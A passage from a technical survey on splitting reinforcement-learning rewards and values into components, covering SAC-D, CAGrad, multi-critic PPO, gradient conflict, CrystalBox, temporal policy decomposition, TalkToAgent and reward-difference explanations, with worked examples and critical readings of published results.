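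MacGlashan and colleagues base their rule on the purpose of the second critic, which is to correct overestimation. Overestimation arises because the actor is trained to choose actions with high composite values, so the correction should apply to the composite value. No part of SAC-D maximizes the safety value by itself, so that value needs no separate correction.

### CAGrad and the shared critic

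The component outputs share most of the critic's layers, so a change that improves one prediction can worsen another. Each component i has its own loss, and the gradient of that loss, g_i, is the direction of parameter change that increases it fastest. Training steps in the opposite direction. If g is the gradient used for an update, a small step along −g lowers component i's loss in proportion to the inner product g_i · g. When two components' gradients have a negative inner product, a small step that uses only one component's gradient raises the other's loss.

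CAGrad, short for conflict-averse gradient descent, looks for a step that helps the worst-off component. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) introduced it for networks that learn several tasks at once, and SAC-D treats each component as a task. *Beyond Losses Reweighting* (2022) states the problem as

max_g min_i g_i · g, subject to ‖g − g_0‖ ≤ c ‖g_0‖

where g_0 is the average gradient and c limits how far the step may depart from it (0.5 in SAC-D). For example, take a network with only two parameters and two components with gradients (6, 2) and (−2, 2). Their inner product is −8, so they conflict. The average is (2, 2), and its inner products with the two gradients are 16 and 0, so an ordinary step improves the first component and does nothing for the second. CAGrad chooses (1, 3) instead, with inner products of 12 and 4. The first component improves a little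 less and the second now improves too. Because the step stays close to the average gradient, the method still converges to an optimum of the average loss.

In SAC-D, CAGrad mostly limited the effect of very large errors. MacGlashan and colleagues tracked the weight it gave to each component's gradient and found that components with higher losses tended to get lower weights.

### The comparison over eight environments

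The researchers compared four methods on Lunar Lander, two versions of Bipedal Walker, and five simulated bodies that learn to move forward (Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid). These environments already computed their rewards as sums, so the researchers only had to expose the components. They used published SAC settings for every method, did no extra tuning for the split versions, and trained each method ten times per environment.

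The naive version of SAC-D, which uses separate minimums and no CAGrad, scored well below SAC overall. Replacing the separate minimums with a single one brought SAC-D close to SAC in most environments. With CAGrad as well, it scored slightly higher than SAC overall, although its results varied more between runs. A designer can therefore get component values without giving up performance, but this takes more than adding outputs to the critic.

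SAC-D without CAGrad failed badly in one environment, the four-legged Ant, where it scored lower than every other method, including the naive version. MacGlashan and colleagues traced this to the rarity of falls. Even an untrained Ant seldom ends an episode early, so the critic has few examples of an ending. When an episode does end, all future progress, control costs and rewards for staying upright disappear at once. Suppose the critic predicts 300 more points of progress and 250 points of control cost, and then the episode ends. A single critic is wrong by 50 points because the two errors mostly cancel, but a split critic is wrong by 300 on one output and 250 on another, so its squared errors are far larger.

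To test this explanation, the researchers trained SAC and SAC-D in a version of Ant whose episodes never end early. Both did better than in the original environment, the gap between them shrank considerably, and SAC-D's loss fell to normal levels. CAGrad had solved the same problem in the original environment by giving the huge gradients little weight.

In Bipedal Walker Hardcore, where a two-legged robot has to cross obstacles, SAC-D with CAGrad unexpectedly did significantly better than SAC. The experiments ran data collection and learning on separate machines, so differences in speed could have given the methods different data. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with exactly one learning update per environment step, and SAC-D with CAGrad was still ahead after a million updates. They suggest that predicting several quantities may help the network learn useful features, but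 they don't claim that splitting the value improves performance in general.

CAGrad is slow because it solves a small optimization problem at every update. In Bipedal Walker Hardcore, SAC made 174 updates a second, SAC-D 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad only 26. At those rates, a million updates take about 1.6, 2 and 11 hours. The Ant result suggests that, in some cases, making endings easier to predict could replace CAGrad and take less time.

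### A robot critic with task and grasp values

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation*, use a critic with two outputs to train robots to pick up and move objects. One output predicts a reward for completing the task. The other predicts a shaping reward for gripping, which is based on the gripper's width or torque and includes a penalty for switching between open and closed. One actor moves the arm and another opens and closes the gripper, and both learn from this critic.

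The aim was faster and more stable learning. On real robots, noisy camera images gave a single critic much larger gradients than in simulation, and its policies often collapsed. The team expected two simpler predictions to be easier to learn. They compared their system with HIL-SERL, an existing method in which a person corrects the robot during training, and tested each policy in 20 attempts per task:

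| Task | HIL-SERL | Split critic |
|---|---|---|
| Move a tennis ball | 60% | 80% |
| Move a banana | 60% | 90% |
| Put a pot back in place | 0% | 55% |
| Move two blocks (simulated humanoid) | 25% | 95% |

The new system also needed less human help, but the comparison doesn't show how much the split critic contributed, because Li and colleagues also changed how the gripper learns, trained both actors on a shared critic and added the gripping reward, and didn't test these changes separately. On the tennis ball, the difference was 16 successes against 12, with 20 attempts each.

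The system's critic, Hybrid Reward Architecture, is named after HRA, but its outputs bootstrap on actions from the shared policy rather than each on its own best action, so they avoid HRA's main fault. Using them as explanations would still require care. The targets take the minimum separately for each output, which SAC-D avoids, and the task output includes the gripper's entropy bonus, so its "task value" partly reflects a reward for randomness.

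### State values and advantages

Many robot controllers learn with proximal policy optimization (PPO), whose critic usually estimates a state value, V(s), the expected return when the agent follows its policy from state s. This critic doesn't take an action as input, so PPO judges an action by comparing what happened after it with V(s). The difference is called the advantage. An action with a positive advantage turned out better than the policy's average, and PPO makes it more likely.

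State values split by objective just as action values do. A critic with one output per objective gives V_c(s), and for each step the agent computes

δ_t,c = r_t,c + γ V_c(s_(t+1)) − V_c(s_t)

A_t,c = δ_t,c + γλ δ_(t+1),c + (γλ)² δ_(t+2),c + …

where δ is the surprise at one step and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the estimate relies on observed rewards before trusting the critic. These formulas are linear, so the weighted component advantages add up to the composite advantage, as long as the component state values add up to the composite one.

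Researchers combine component critics in different ways. *Contact-Guided Exploration for Non-Prehensile Locomanipulation with Multi-Critic RL* (2026) groups a robot's rewards into three streams and takes a weighted sum of their advantages. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) trains separate critics for walking, arm movement and the timing of foot contacts, and rescales each advantage before adding them. Rescaling keeps other rewards from outweighing rare ones, such as those for foot contacts. But it also changes the weights, since an objective whose advantages barely vary then counts as much as one whose advantages vary widely. As a result, the sum no longer matches the designer's composite reward.

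In the open-road example, suppose the policy nearly always slows down, so the state values are about 4 for progress and −1 for safety. Speeding has action values of 9 for progress and −6.5 for safety, so its average advantages are about +5 and −5.5. The opposite signs of these component advantages show that speeding trades safety for progress.

These values are averages over many attempts, and the advantage from a single attempt can be very different. If λ is 1 and the agent speeds once without crashing, the safety advantage is +1, because the agent avoided even the small expected loss. If it crashes, the advantage is −99. The average is −5.5 because 6.5 percent of attempts end in a crash.

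The more serious limit is that state values can't compare actions the agent hasn't tried. For each objective c, V_c(s) is a single number for the whole state. These numbers can show that the critic predicts little progress and some danger, but not whether braking harder would have changed either prediction. With state values alone, an advantage can be estimated only for the action taken, and in a continuous environment the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state to try another. MacGlashan and colleagues prefer action values for this reason. Their influence measure, which is how far removing one component would shift the actor's next step, also requires action values.

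### Action conflict and gradient conflict

Researchers who train PPO with several objectives often report how much the objectives conflict, but they usually measure gradient conflict, in which objectives push the network's parameters in opposing directions during a training step. They detect it when the cosine of the angle between two objectives' gradients is negative. This differs from an action conflict, which is a property of a state rather than a training step.

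The gradients of two objectives can conflict even when the objectives never favour different actions in the same state. Suppose more throttle on open roads improves progress without affecting safety. At junctions, less throttle improves safety without affecting progress, because waiting traffic blocks the car either way. There is no action conflict in either place, but if increasing one parameter raises the throttle everywhere, the progress gradient will increase that parameter and the safety gradient will decrease it. A network with enough capacity to treat the two places differently could satisfy both objectives.

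An action conflict may also not show up in the gradients. PPO averages gradients over a batch, so a few states where the objectives strongly disagree may barely affect the average if the objectives agree on thousands of others. In SAC-D, CAGrad combines gradients of the critic's prediction errors rather than of action preferences, so these gradients can conflict in the critic's shared layers even when two objectives favour the same action in every state.

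### How often gradients oppose each other

In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) measured gradient conflict while developing D3PO, a version of PPO that trains one policy for many weightings of the objectives. The policy and critic receive the weights as input, and the critic estimates a separate state value for each objective. In continuous control tasks, the objectives' gradients opposed each other in 36 to 53 percent of training steps. Conflict was less common early in training, when skills such as staying upright served every objective, and increased as the policy approached the point where one objective could improve only at another's expense. In the tasks with the most complex controls, it often levelled off at 30 to 55 percent of steps for a given pair of objectives.

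These shares are hard to interpret without a baseline. Two unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions have a negative cosine half the time, so a rate near 50 percent could mean strong opposition or no relationship. The size of the cosine would help distinguish these two cases.

When PPO adds the advantages together, positive and negative values partly cancel. In several tasks, the measured cancellation was 50 to 65 percent of the advantages' total size. In the open-road example, advantages of +5 and −5.5 have a total size of 10.5 but a sum of −0.5, so about 95 percent cancels. For an agent whose goal is the composite reward, −0.5 is the correct signal, so the cancellation isn't necessarily a loss.

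The paper's mathematics supports this reading. PPO limits each update using the ratio ρ of an action's new probability to its old one. Within a set range, usually 0.8 to 1.2, the gradient is the same whether the agent adds the advantages first or computes a loss for each objective and adds the losses. Outside that range, PPO ignores any advantage that would push ρ further away, a rule called clipping. The two methods then give different gradients if the objectives' advantages have opposite signs.

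Ambadkar and colleagues give an example with two equally weighted objectives, advantages of +1 and −0.9, and a probability ratio ρ above the upper clipping limit. PPO adds the weighted advantages first, which gives +0.05. This would push ρ further up, so PPO clips it and makes no change. D3PO clips each objective separately, which removes the +1 but keeps the −0.9, so it makes the action less likely. The action was slightly better on balance, so this update goes against the composite reward, although the researchers describe it as preserving a valid signal that early summing destroys. D3PO's clipping further limits changes that would worsen one objective, which may make training more stable but doesn't make it follow the original goal more closely.

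The brake did seem to help. Ambadkar and colleagues compared three ways of combining advantages by hypervolume, a measure of how large a range of good trade-offs the policy can reach (in units of 10⁵):

| Task | Sum first | Rescale each, then sum | Clip each, then sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 1.50 | 2.67 | 3.76 |
| Hopper | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| Ant | 1.53 | 1.60 | 1.91 |

They credit most of the improvement to separate clipping. That holds for Ant, but in Humanoid rescaling added 1.17 and separate clipping added 1.09, so the two mattered about equally. The differences in Hopper are small compared with the variation between runs.

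### Giving the task priority

Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, change the gradients themselves. They divide a robot's rewards into task objectives, such as reaching a target speed, and regularizers, such as penalties for high torque that make movements smoother. Their method, GCR-PPO, computes a separate gradient for each reward. When a regularizer's gradient conflicts with a task gradient, the method removes the conflicting part from the regularizer and leaves the task gradient alone:

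g_reg ← g_reg − (g_reg · g_task / ‖g_task‖²) g_task

If the earlier gradient (6, 2) belongs to the task and (−2, 2) to a regularizer, the formula changes the regularizer's gradient to (−0.8, 2.4), which is perpendicular to the task's. The new sum is (5.2, 4.4). The task gradient's inner product with the step rises from 32 for the plain sum to 40, the same as it would be without a regularizer. The inner product for the regularizer's original gradient falls from 0 to −1.6, so the regularizer's objective gets slightly worse. When two task objectives or two regularizers conflict, each gradient loses the part that opposes the other.

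Munn and colleagues compared GCR-PPO with ordinary PPO on 13 standard robot tasks. GCR-PPO did better on 10, and the average improvement across all 13 was 4.6 percent. Most of that improvement came from two humanoid tasks, with gains of 19 and 34 percent; the average for the other 11 was about 0.6 percent. Tasks with more conflicting pairs of rewards tended to gain more (a rank correlation of 0.74). However, the number of possible pairs also rises with the number of rewards, so the correlation may partly reflect task complexity.

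They also built harder tasks by adding style objectives to humanoid running and throwing, and tested which parts of the method mattered. The figures are average changes relative to PPO:

| Method | Standard tasks | Added style objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Separate critic outputs only | +2.1% | −12.0% |
| Gradient projection without priorities | +4.8% | −17.3% |
| Gradient projection with priorities | +4.6% | +41.2% |

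Splitting the critic alone therefore barely improved performance, and it reduced performance in the harder tasks. Priorities had no effect in the standard tasks, whose designers had already tuned the rewards for PPO, but had a large effect in the others. The full method slowed training by up to 54 percent.

Projection can make the actor's choices harder to explain. The critic's outputs still describe the current policy, but the actor no longer follows the gradient of the composite reward. It may settle on an action with a lower weighted sum of objectives than an alternative, because a regularizer's influence was reduced during training. Someone inspecting the component values could mistake this for an error. SAC-D avoids this problem because it applies CAGrad only to the critics, and its actor still maximizes the composite value.

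### Where to combine the objectives

Another comparison casts doubt on whether combining objectives late is generally better. In *One Policy, Many Styles*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simulated humanoids to walk with adjustable preferences for five aspects of style: energy use, arm swing, foot height, step width and smoothness. They combined the objectives as rewards, as advantages or, like D3PO, as separately clipped losses. In ProtoMotions, one of the two software systems they used, they also tested gradient projection without priorities. They measured how strongly each aspect responded to a change in its own weight, and how much that change affected the other four.

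| System and method | Hypervolume | Response | Leakage | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions: rewards | 0.316 | 0.454 | 0.285 | 0.761 |
| ProtoMotions: advantages | 0.109 | 0.232 | 0.108 | 0.409 |
| ProtoMotions: losses | 0.103 | 0.225 | 0.112 | 0.414 |
| ProtoMotions: projection | 0.104 | 0.233 | 0.114 | 0.393 |
| MimicKit: rewards | 0.238 | 0.510 | 0.402 | 0.870 |
| MimicKit: advantages | 0.298 | 0.485 | 0.350 | 0.865 |
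| MimicKit: losses | 0.290 | 0.500 | 0.352 | 0.858 |

In ProtoMotions, combining the rewards at the start gave about three times the range of trade-offs and nearly twice the task reward as combining later. In MimicKit, combining later gave the wider range, and the task rewards were almost equal. Combining later leaked less in both systems. The results were less consistent in a small driving simulator test, where combining losses leaked least but combining advantages leaked slightly more than combining rewards. Combining advantages also responded far more strongly to the weights than combining rewards did.

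Clipping each objective separately had no clear benefit over adding the advantages first in either humanoid system, unlike in Ambadkar and colleagues' results. The findings don't directly contradict each other, because the two teams used different tasks and D3PO includes a term that pushes the policy to behave differently under different weights. For now, a designer has to test the options on the task in question. If combining rewards at the start works best, as it did in ProtoMotions, the trained agent's critic has a single output, and its component values have to be learned separately.

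## Splitting the value of a policy that is already trained

Many working policies have no component values because their critics have a single output. Retraining with a split critic would produce a different policy, which might perform worse. The component values would also describe that new policy instead of the one in use. A designer who wants to keep the policy unchanged can run it many times, record every reward component and estimate the component values from the records.

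### Why new runs are necessary

The composite value doesn't contain enough information to recover its parts. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, show why with an example much like the earlier fork with two equally good branches. The start has the same value whichever branch the agent will take, so that value isn't enough to determine how the reward divides between objectives.

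Yau and colleagues conclude that the missing information has to be collected during training. Their proof covers only methods that examine the finished values, so it doesn't rule out running the policy again. But new runs can't reveal what the agent predicted when it chose an action. One of their blackjack agents had learned from a small, fixed set of past games and overestimated its chance of going bust after taking another card, so it stopped too early. Simulating new games would give the true chance, but wouldn't reveal the overestimate behind the agent's choice. Component values estimated from new runs therefore describe what an action leads to, and they explain the agent's choice only if its own estimates were accurate.

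### How CrystalBox works

Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2024), in *CrystalBox*, apply this approach to controllers of computer systems, such as a program that chooses the picture quality of a video stream. What happens next depends partly on outside conditions that are hard to model, such as the speed of the viewer's connection. Developers therefore train these controllers in simulators that replay traces, which are recordings of real or artificially generated conditions. CrystalBox uses the same simulator and leaves the policy unchanged:

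1. Pick a trace and run the policy against it.
2. In some runs, let the policy choose every action. In others, force an exploratory first action and let the policy choose all the later ones.
3. Add up the discounted rewards for each component separately, G_c = r_c,0 + γ r_c,1 + γ² r_c,2 + …, and stop after about five steps.
4. Rescale each component's sums to the range 0 to 1, so that components with large rewards don't dominate the training.
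5. Train a network to predict every G_c from the state and the first action.
6. To explain a decision, ask the network for its predictions for the chosen action and for an alternative, and compare them.

This is a Monte Carlo method that averages the rewards observed after an action and doesn't bootstrap. HRA and drQ differ in how they choose the next action, but this method doesn't need to make that choice because every component's sum comes from the same run of the same policy.

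The network receives the policy's internal summary of the state instead of the raw state, which makes early training less noisy. It has shared layers followed by a separate set of layers for each component. An extended version of *CrystalBox* (2023) gives two rules for collecting data. The first is to skip a few steps between recorded states, because neighbouring states share most of their future rewards. The second is to leave rewards that come after a forced action out of the totals for earlier states, since the policy would not have taken that action.

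Stopping after five steps is the largest simplification. With a constant reward and γ = 0.99, the first five steps contain only about 5 percent of the full value. Leaving out the rest matters little when two actions differ only in their immediate effects, because the missing part is nearly the same for both. Patel and colleagues argue that effects are usually immediate in computer systems, where a lower video quality shows up within one step. But a video step lasts a few seconds, so an action that slowly uses up the downloaded video and causes a stall half a minute later would appear harmless.

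### Why the first action has to be forced

A policy that always takes the same action in a given state produces no data about the other actions. The textbook chapter *Monte Carlo Methods* addresses this with "exploring starts", in which every combination of state and action has some chance of beginning a run. In the driving example, a car that always slows down on the open road would produce no data on speeding there. A network trained on its runs would still return progress and safety values for speeding, but they would be extrapolated from other situations.

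CrystalBox forces only the first action, because random later actions would distort the values, as exploration does in decomposed SARSA.

Another approach uses records of almost any behaviour. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, learn a separate value for each number of future steps. In their method, the expected reward from component c over the next h steps has the target

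r_c + γ Q_c,h−1(s', a')

where a' is the action that the existing policy would take in s', and Q_c,0 is zero. The recorded action a can come from any source, as long as the data include every action. Subtracting the value for h − 1 steps from the value for h steps, and undoing the discount, gives the reward expected at one particular step. The result is split by time as well as by objective.

The test case was a simulated taxi that gains 10 points for picking up a passenger and 20 for delivering them, and loses 100 if it runs out of fuel. Each attempted move uses a unit of fuel and has a 10 percent chance of failing because of traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi usually goes straight for the passenger and completes the trip around step 10. With 9 units, it refuels first and doesn't reach the passenger until about step 18.

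Because the taxi's world is small, Ruggeri and colleagues could compare the learned probability of each event at each step with the exact one:

| Event | Mean squared error, chosen actions | Mean squared error, rejected actions | Largest error, chosen actions | Largest error, rejected actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.00019 | 0.00011 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Running out of fuel | 0.000004 | 0.000007 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
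| Ordinary move | 0.00049 | 0.00059 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

They conclude that the explanations are reliable, which the average errors support but the largest errors don't. An error of 0.34 in the probability of running out of fuel changes the expected penalty by 34 points, more than the taxi earns for the whole trip. For five of the six events they tested, the largest error was greater for rejected actions than for chosen ones, and any comparison between two actions depends on the estimates for rejected actions.

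### Why frequent rewards reduce the noise

Monte Carlo estimates are noisy when most runs contain no reward and a few contain a very large one. When the driving agent slows down on the open road, its safety value is −1, but a single run gives either 0 or −100, with a standard deviation of about 10. The typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so reducing it to 0.1 takes about 10,000 runs. For a reward whose total has a standard deviation of 1, 100 runs are enough.

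Patel and colleagues rely on this difference. A maze or chess game may give a reward only at the end, whereas a video controller gets feedback on every few seconds of video. This argument fits picture quality better than stalling. The extended version cites a Google study in which more than 93 percent of YouTube streams never stalled. Most of the traces used in CrystalBox's video tests also come from connections much faster than the best picture quality requires. The stalling component is therefore zero in most runs and needs far more data than the quality component.

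### Two similar video streams

A streaming service divides a video into chunks a few seconds long and stores each one at several quality levels. The controller chooses the quality of the next chunk. The viewer's device buffers chunks it has downloaded but not yet played, and the video stalls if the buffer runs out. The reward adds up three components: picture quality, a penalty for changes in quality, and a penalty for stalling.

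Patel and colleagues picked two moments with very similar histories. In both, chunk sizes and download times had fluctuated while the buffer stayed constant. The controller chose medium quality in the first and high quality in the second. An operator might want to know why it did not choose the alternative in each case, and why its choices differed in such similar situations.

They first tried LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple linear model around one decision and lists the inputs with the most weight. For both actions in both states, the main inputs were recent download times, chunk sizes and the buffer. That list shows what information the controller used but doesn't distinguish one decision from the other.

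CrystalBox's predictions distinguished the two states. In the first state, high quality carried a substantial expected penalty for stalling, and medium quality had the higher total because it reduced that penalty. This looks like an action conflict between picture quality and stalling. In the second state, there was no expected stalling penalty, so high quality's better picture gave it the higher total.

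The example doesn't show that input-based methods always fail. The researchers tested only LIME and hypothesize that the result extends to other methods. CrystalBox also answers only part of the operator's second question, because it doesn't identify which detail of the first history made a stall more likely. An input-based method applied to CrystalBox's stalling prediction might find that detail.

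### Tests on new traces

Patel and colleagues tested CrystalBox on two existing controllers, Maguro and Aurora. Maguro was the best video controller on Puffer, a public streaming platform for research. Aurora handles congestion control by deciding how fast a computer sends data over a connection. CrystalBox can handle Aurora's continuous actions because its predictor takes the action as an input. In both tasks the reward is a weighted sum, as *Automatic Curriculum Generation for Learning Adaptation in Networking* (2022) sets out. For congestion control, the components are throughput (the rate at which data arrives), latency (delay) and lost data.

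The researchers compared CrystalBox with two methods that simulate possible futures whenever someone asks for an explanation. Naive sampling replays randomly chosen training traces. Distribution-aware sampling groups the traces and draws from the group most similar to recent conditions. On held-out traces, CrystalBox had the lowest squared errors for all three components in both tasks, for both chosen and rejected actions. The researchers plot these errors without giving numerical values. CrystalBox answered in under 10 milliseconds, while the sampling methods took 50 to 250 milliseconds.

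The advantage was smaller when the video test included every trace, because the best policy on a fast connection is to send the highest quality, and all three methods predict that well. The video test measures errors against the outcomes of individual runs, whereas Juozapaitis and colleagues could calculate the exact component values in Cliffworld. Individual outcomes vary by chance, so even a perfect predictor would have some error. The test can therefore rank the three methods but can't establish how accurate the best one is.

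A second test used the predictions as alarms. The researchers set a threshold for each component and checked whether a method warned of the returns that really crossed it:

| Task and actions | CrystalBox | Sampling methods |
|---|---|---|
| Video, chosen actions | Detected most quality drops and long stalls, with few false alarms | Missed every long stall; detected large quality changes better, with more false alarms |
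| Video, rejected actions | Detected far more quality drops and stalls, with a false-alarm rate about 5 percent higher | Detected fewer; distribution-aware sampling did better than naive sampling |
| Congestion control, rejected actions | Detected drops in throughput and high latency well, but gave many false alarms for lost data | Generally detected fewer |

The weakness in predicting lost data can create false conflicts. Sending faster usually improves throughput, so wrongly predicting heavy losses would make throughput and loss appear to conflict when they don't.

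Patel and colleagues also asked whether the predictor would improve if it were trained together with the congestion controller. When they gave the predictor more weight in training, the controller got worse and the predictor didn't improve. When they gave it less weight, the controller performed almost as well as normal, but the predictions got worse. They suggest that the noisy returns were hard to learn from while the policy kept changing. This is a good reason to fit this kind of predictor to a finished policy. It doesn't contradict the success of SAC-D, which bootstraps its component values instead of learning them from returns.

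An operator can use the finished predictor to adjust the reward. In one case, a video controller kept lowering the quality even when conditions seemed good. For each state where this happened, the researchers compared the value of lowering the quality with that of keeping it steady, and noted which component differed most. With a weight of 100 on stalling, it was usually the stalling component. With weights of 25 and 10, the controller lowered the quality less often, and stalling was less often the largest difference. This shows that the high weight on stalling was causing the frequent drops in quality. Whether 10 is a better weight depends on how many extra stalls viewers would accept.

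### When the trace depends on the action

*CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) shows that a video controller's choices affect the connection speeds recorded in a trace. Replaying the trace wrongly assumes that the connection would have behaved the same way whatever the controller did. A connection takes time to reach full speed, and a small, low-quality chunk may finish downloading first. The recorded speed then understates what a larger chunk would have achieved.

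The CausalSim paper measured the effect with more than ten months of data from Puffer, which assigns viewers to different controllers at random. A standard simulator that replays the recorded speeds had errors of 49 to 68 percent in predicting how often a controller's streams would stall. CausalSim, which first estimates the underlying state of the network, had errors of at most 28 percent. In one case, the standard simulator predicted that a retuned controller would stall 1.34 times as often as a rival, but in real use it stalled 0.7 times as often.

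The same error can affect CrystalBox's forced actions. If the controller that produced a trace chose low quality and CrystalBox forces high quality at that point, the simulator downloads the larger chunk at the speed recorded for the smaller one. That speed is too slow, so the simulator exaggerates the risk of stalling. This makes the rejected action look worse than it is and the conflict between quality and stalling look sharper. Tests on held-out traces can't reveal the error because they replay the recorded speeds in the same way. The error is probably smaller than in the study by Alomar and colleagues, who replaced the whole controller rather than one action, but nobody has measured it for component values.

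### Splitting the reward code with a language model

All these methods need the reward in separate components, and many programs return only the total. *TalkToAgent* gives the work of separating them to a language model, GPT-4.1. Its test system has four connected water tanks and two pumps, and the controller has to keep the two lower tanks at target levels. The reward is

r = −[ 100 (h_1 − s_1)² + 100 (h_2 − s_2)² + ‖u_t − u_(t−1)‖² ]

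where h_1 and h_2 are the water levels, s_1 and s_2 their targets, and u_t the pump settings, all rescaled to a common range. With a description of the tanks to help it, the model should split this reward into three named components: tracking of the first tank, tracking of the second tank and control effort.

The system then runs the trained policy forward in a simulator and records each component over time, without training a predictor. When a user asked what the controller was trying to achieve at one point, the results showed a large penalty for the second tank that shrank quickly with some control effort, followed by a more even balance. Users can also ask about an alternative, such as fixed pump voltages for 200 seconds. This alternative covers ten control steps, whereas CrystalBox estimates the value of a single different action.

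The researchers tested two other parts of the system. For 90 questions, GPT-4.1 chose the right type of explanation 97.5 percent of the time when its instructions included examples, and 96.6 percent without them. They also asked it to write code for ten alternative control policies, repeated this seven times and allowed ten attempts at each. Adding a second language-model agent to diagnose errors reduced the number of attempts and failures. Neither test measured whether the model split a reward correctly.

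The safeguards for the split are also incomplete. If the new code crashes, the diagnosing agent suggests a correction and the model tries again. But code can run without crashing and still be wrong. Suppose both lower tanks are off target by 0.1, so each tracking component should be −1. If the model leaves out the factor of 100 for the second tank, that component becomes −0.01, and the explanation will suggest that the second tank hardly matters. The paper describes another agent that checks whether the code for both rewards and policies does what the user asked, but the instructions printed for that agent mention only policies.

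Adding up the components and comparing the sum with the original reward at every step would catch this error, since the total would be −1.01 instead of −2 before control effort. The paper reports no such check, although it would take only a few lines of code. The check would miss errors that leave the total unchanged, such as swapping the names of the two tanks. Changing one water level at a time and seeing which component changes would reveal a swap.

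### Requirements and costs

| Method | What it requires | How it covers rejected actions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component values learned during training | Access to the training process | Exploration during training | A split critic; no extra runs afterwards |
| CrystalBox | Simulator, traces and separate rewards | Forced first actions | Many runs once, then under 10 milliseconds per answer |
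| Temporal policy decomposition | Recorded steps with separate rewards, and the policy's choices | Data from other behaviour | Learning a value for every number of steps |
| *TalkToAgent* | Simulator and reward code | A new simulation for each alternative | Simulation and language-model calls for every question |

A simulator is the hardest requirement to meet outside computer networks and industrial processes. Making a real car speed to learn the safety value of speeding would be unacceptable. Temporal policy decomposition can learn from existing records, but only if they include the actions the policy rejects. The records must also list each reward separately, because totals alone are as ambiguous as the composite value.

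Forced actions only show what happens when the policy departs once from its usual behaviour, in states that the simulator reaches. A dangerous state that appears in one run out of 10,000 will have few records for any action, and an average error over common states won't show how poor the estimates for that state are. Starting more runs from rare states would help, if the simulator supports it.

CrystalBox's predictor describes one policy under the conditions in its traces, so it needs new runs and retraining when the controller or the mix of connections changes. *TalkToAgent* simulates the current policy for each question and needs no retraining, but its answers are only as accurate as its model of the tanks, and a worn pump would make that model wrong. Component values learned during training can also become outdated when conditions change. They still help explain a bad decision, because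 the agent continues to act on them after they have stopped being accurate.

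## Measuring disagreement over an action

Finding a conflict in the component values requires comparing two actions on each objective and judging whether the disagreement is large enough to matter. When an agent chooses from a short list of actions, the comparison subtracts one action's value from the other's for each objective. Continuous controls have no obvious second action to compare against, so their measures use the slope of each component value with respect to the action.

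### Subtracting one action from another

Erwig and colleagues introduced the reward difference explanation (RDX), which lists the differences in component value between two actions. With the weights included, the entry for objective c is

Δ_c(s, a, b) = w_c [ Q_c(s, a) − Q_c(s, b) ]

A positive entry is an advantage of a over b, and a negative entry is a disadvantage. The entries add up to the difference in composite value, Q(s, a) − Q(s, b), so the RDX accounts for the whole preference.

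The original formula has no w_c because the reward components in that work already contain their weights. When they don't, leaving out w_c can give a misleading difference, with the wrong size and sign. For example, if one action uses 300 more units of energy and energy has a weight of −0.001, the unweighted difference is +300, but the contribution to the choice is −0.3.

In the driving example, subtracting the values for speeding from those for slowing gives:

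| State | Progress | Safety | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, open road | −5 | +5.5 | +0.5 |
| B, queue ahead | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

The signs differ in state A, where the objectives conflict, and agree in state B.

An RDX depends on which alternative action b is compared with the chosen one. In the fruit-gathering task, Erwig and colleagues compared moving right with two other moves. Against moving up, right had four disadvantages that totalled 0.20, and its three largest advantages totalled 0.22. Against moving left, the advantage from a single fruit was 0.14, which exceeded the total of all the disadvantages, about 0.12. A designer looking for close decisions would compare the chosen action with the one that has the second-highest composite value. A user who expected a particular action would compare the chosen action with that one.

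### How far a weight can move

An RDX also shows how much a weight would have to change to reverse the choice. Let Δ be the sum of the entries, and multiply the weight of objective c by a factor k. The sum becomes Δ + (k − 1)Δ_c, which reaches zero at

k = 1 − Δ / Δ_c

For progress in state A, k is 1 − 0.5/(−5) = 1.1, so raising the progress weight from 1 to anything above 1.1 makes speeding the better action. For safety, k is 1 − 0.5/5.5, or about 0.91. This is the same threshold, because only the ratio of the two weights affects the choice and 1/1.1 is about 0.91. In state B, k is about −0.67 for progress and −1.5 for safety. Both are negative, so no positive weight can reverse that choice.

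This calculation holds the component values fixed, so it describes one choice by the current policy, not by a retrained one. If the agent has more than two actions, a third may have a higher value than both before the threshold is reached.

The weights must also be constants. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Objective Coordination for End-to-End Balance and Navigation*, trained a two-wheeled robot with a weight on balance that grows as the robot tilts, while the weight on navigation shrinks. Such a weight can't be factored out of the expectation, because its value will change at later steps. A critic for this robot would have to predict the rewards after weighting. The components of the RDX would still sum to the total difference in value, but there would be no single weight to vary.

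One number can summarize how much of an RDX cancels:

cancellation = 1 − |Σ_c Δ_c| / Σ_c |Δ_c|

The score is 1 − 0.5/10.5, or about 0.95, in state A and 0 in state B. It is an illustration, not a published measure, and it has two weaknesses. It ignores the size of the differences, so +0.001 and −0.001 give the maximum score of 1 even though the choice of action hardly matters. Splitting a component further can also raise the score but never lower it, so a comparison between two agents is fair only if both use the same components.

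### The smallest set of reasons

An RDX with nine objectives is hard to take in at a glance. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it with the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which consists of a set of advantages, MSX⁺, and a set of disadvantages, MSX⁻. The procedure is:

1. Add up the sizes of all the disadvantages. Call the total d.
2. Take advantages from the largest down until their total exceeds d. These form MSX⁺.
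3. Subtract the smallest member of MSX⁺ from that total. The remainder, v, is the "just-insufficient advantage".
4. Take disadvantages from the largest down until their total exceeds v. These form MSX⁻.

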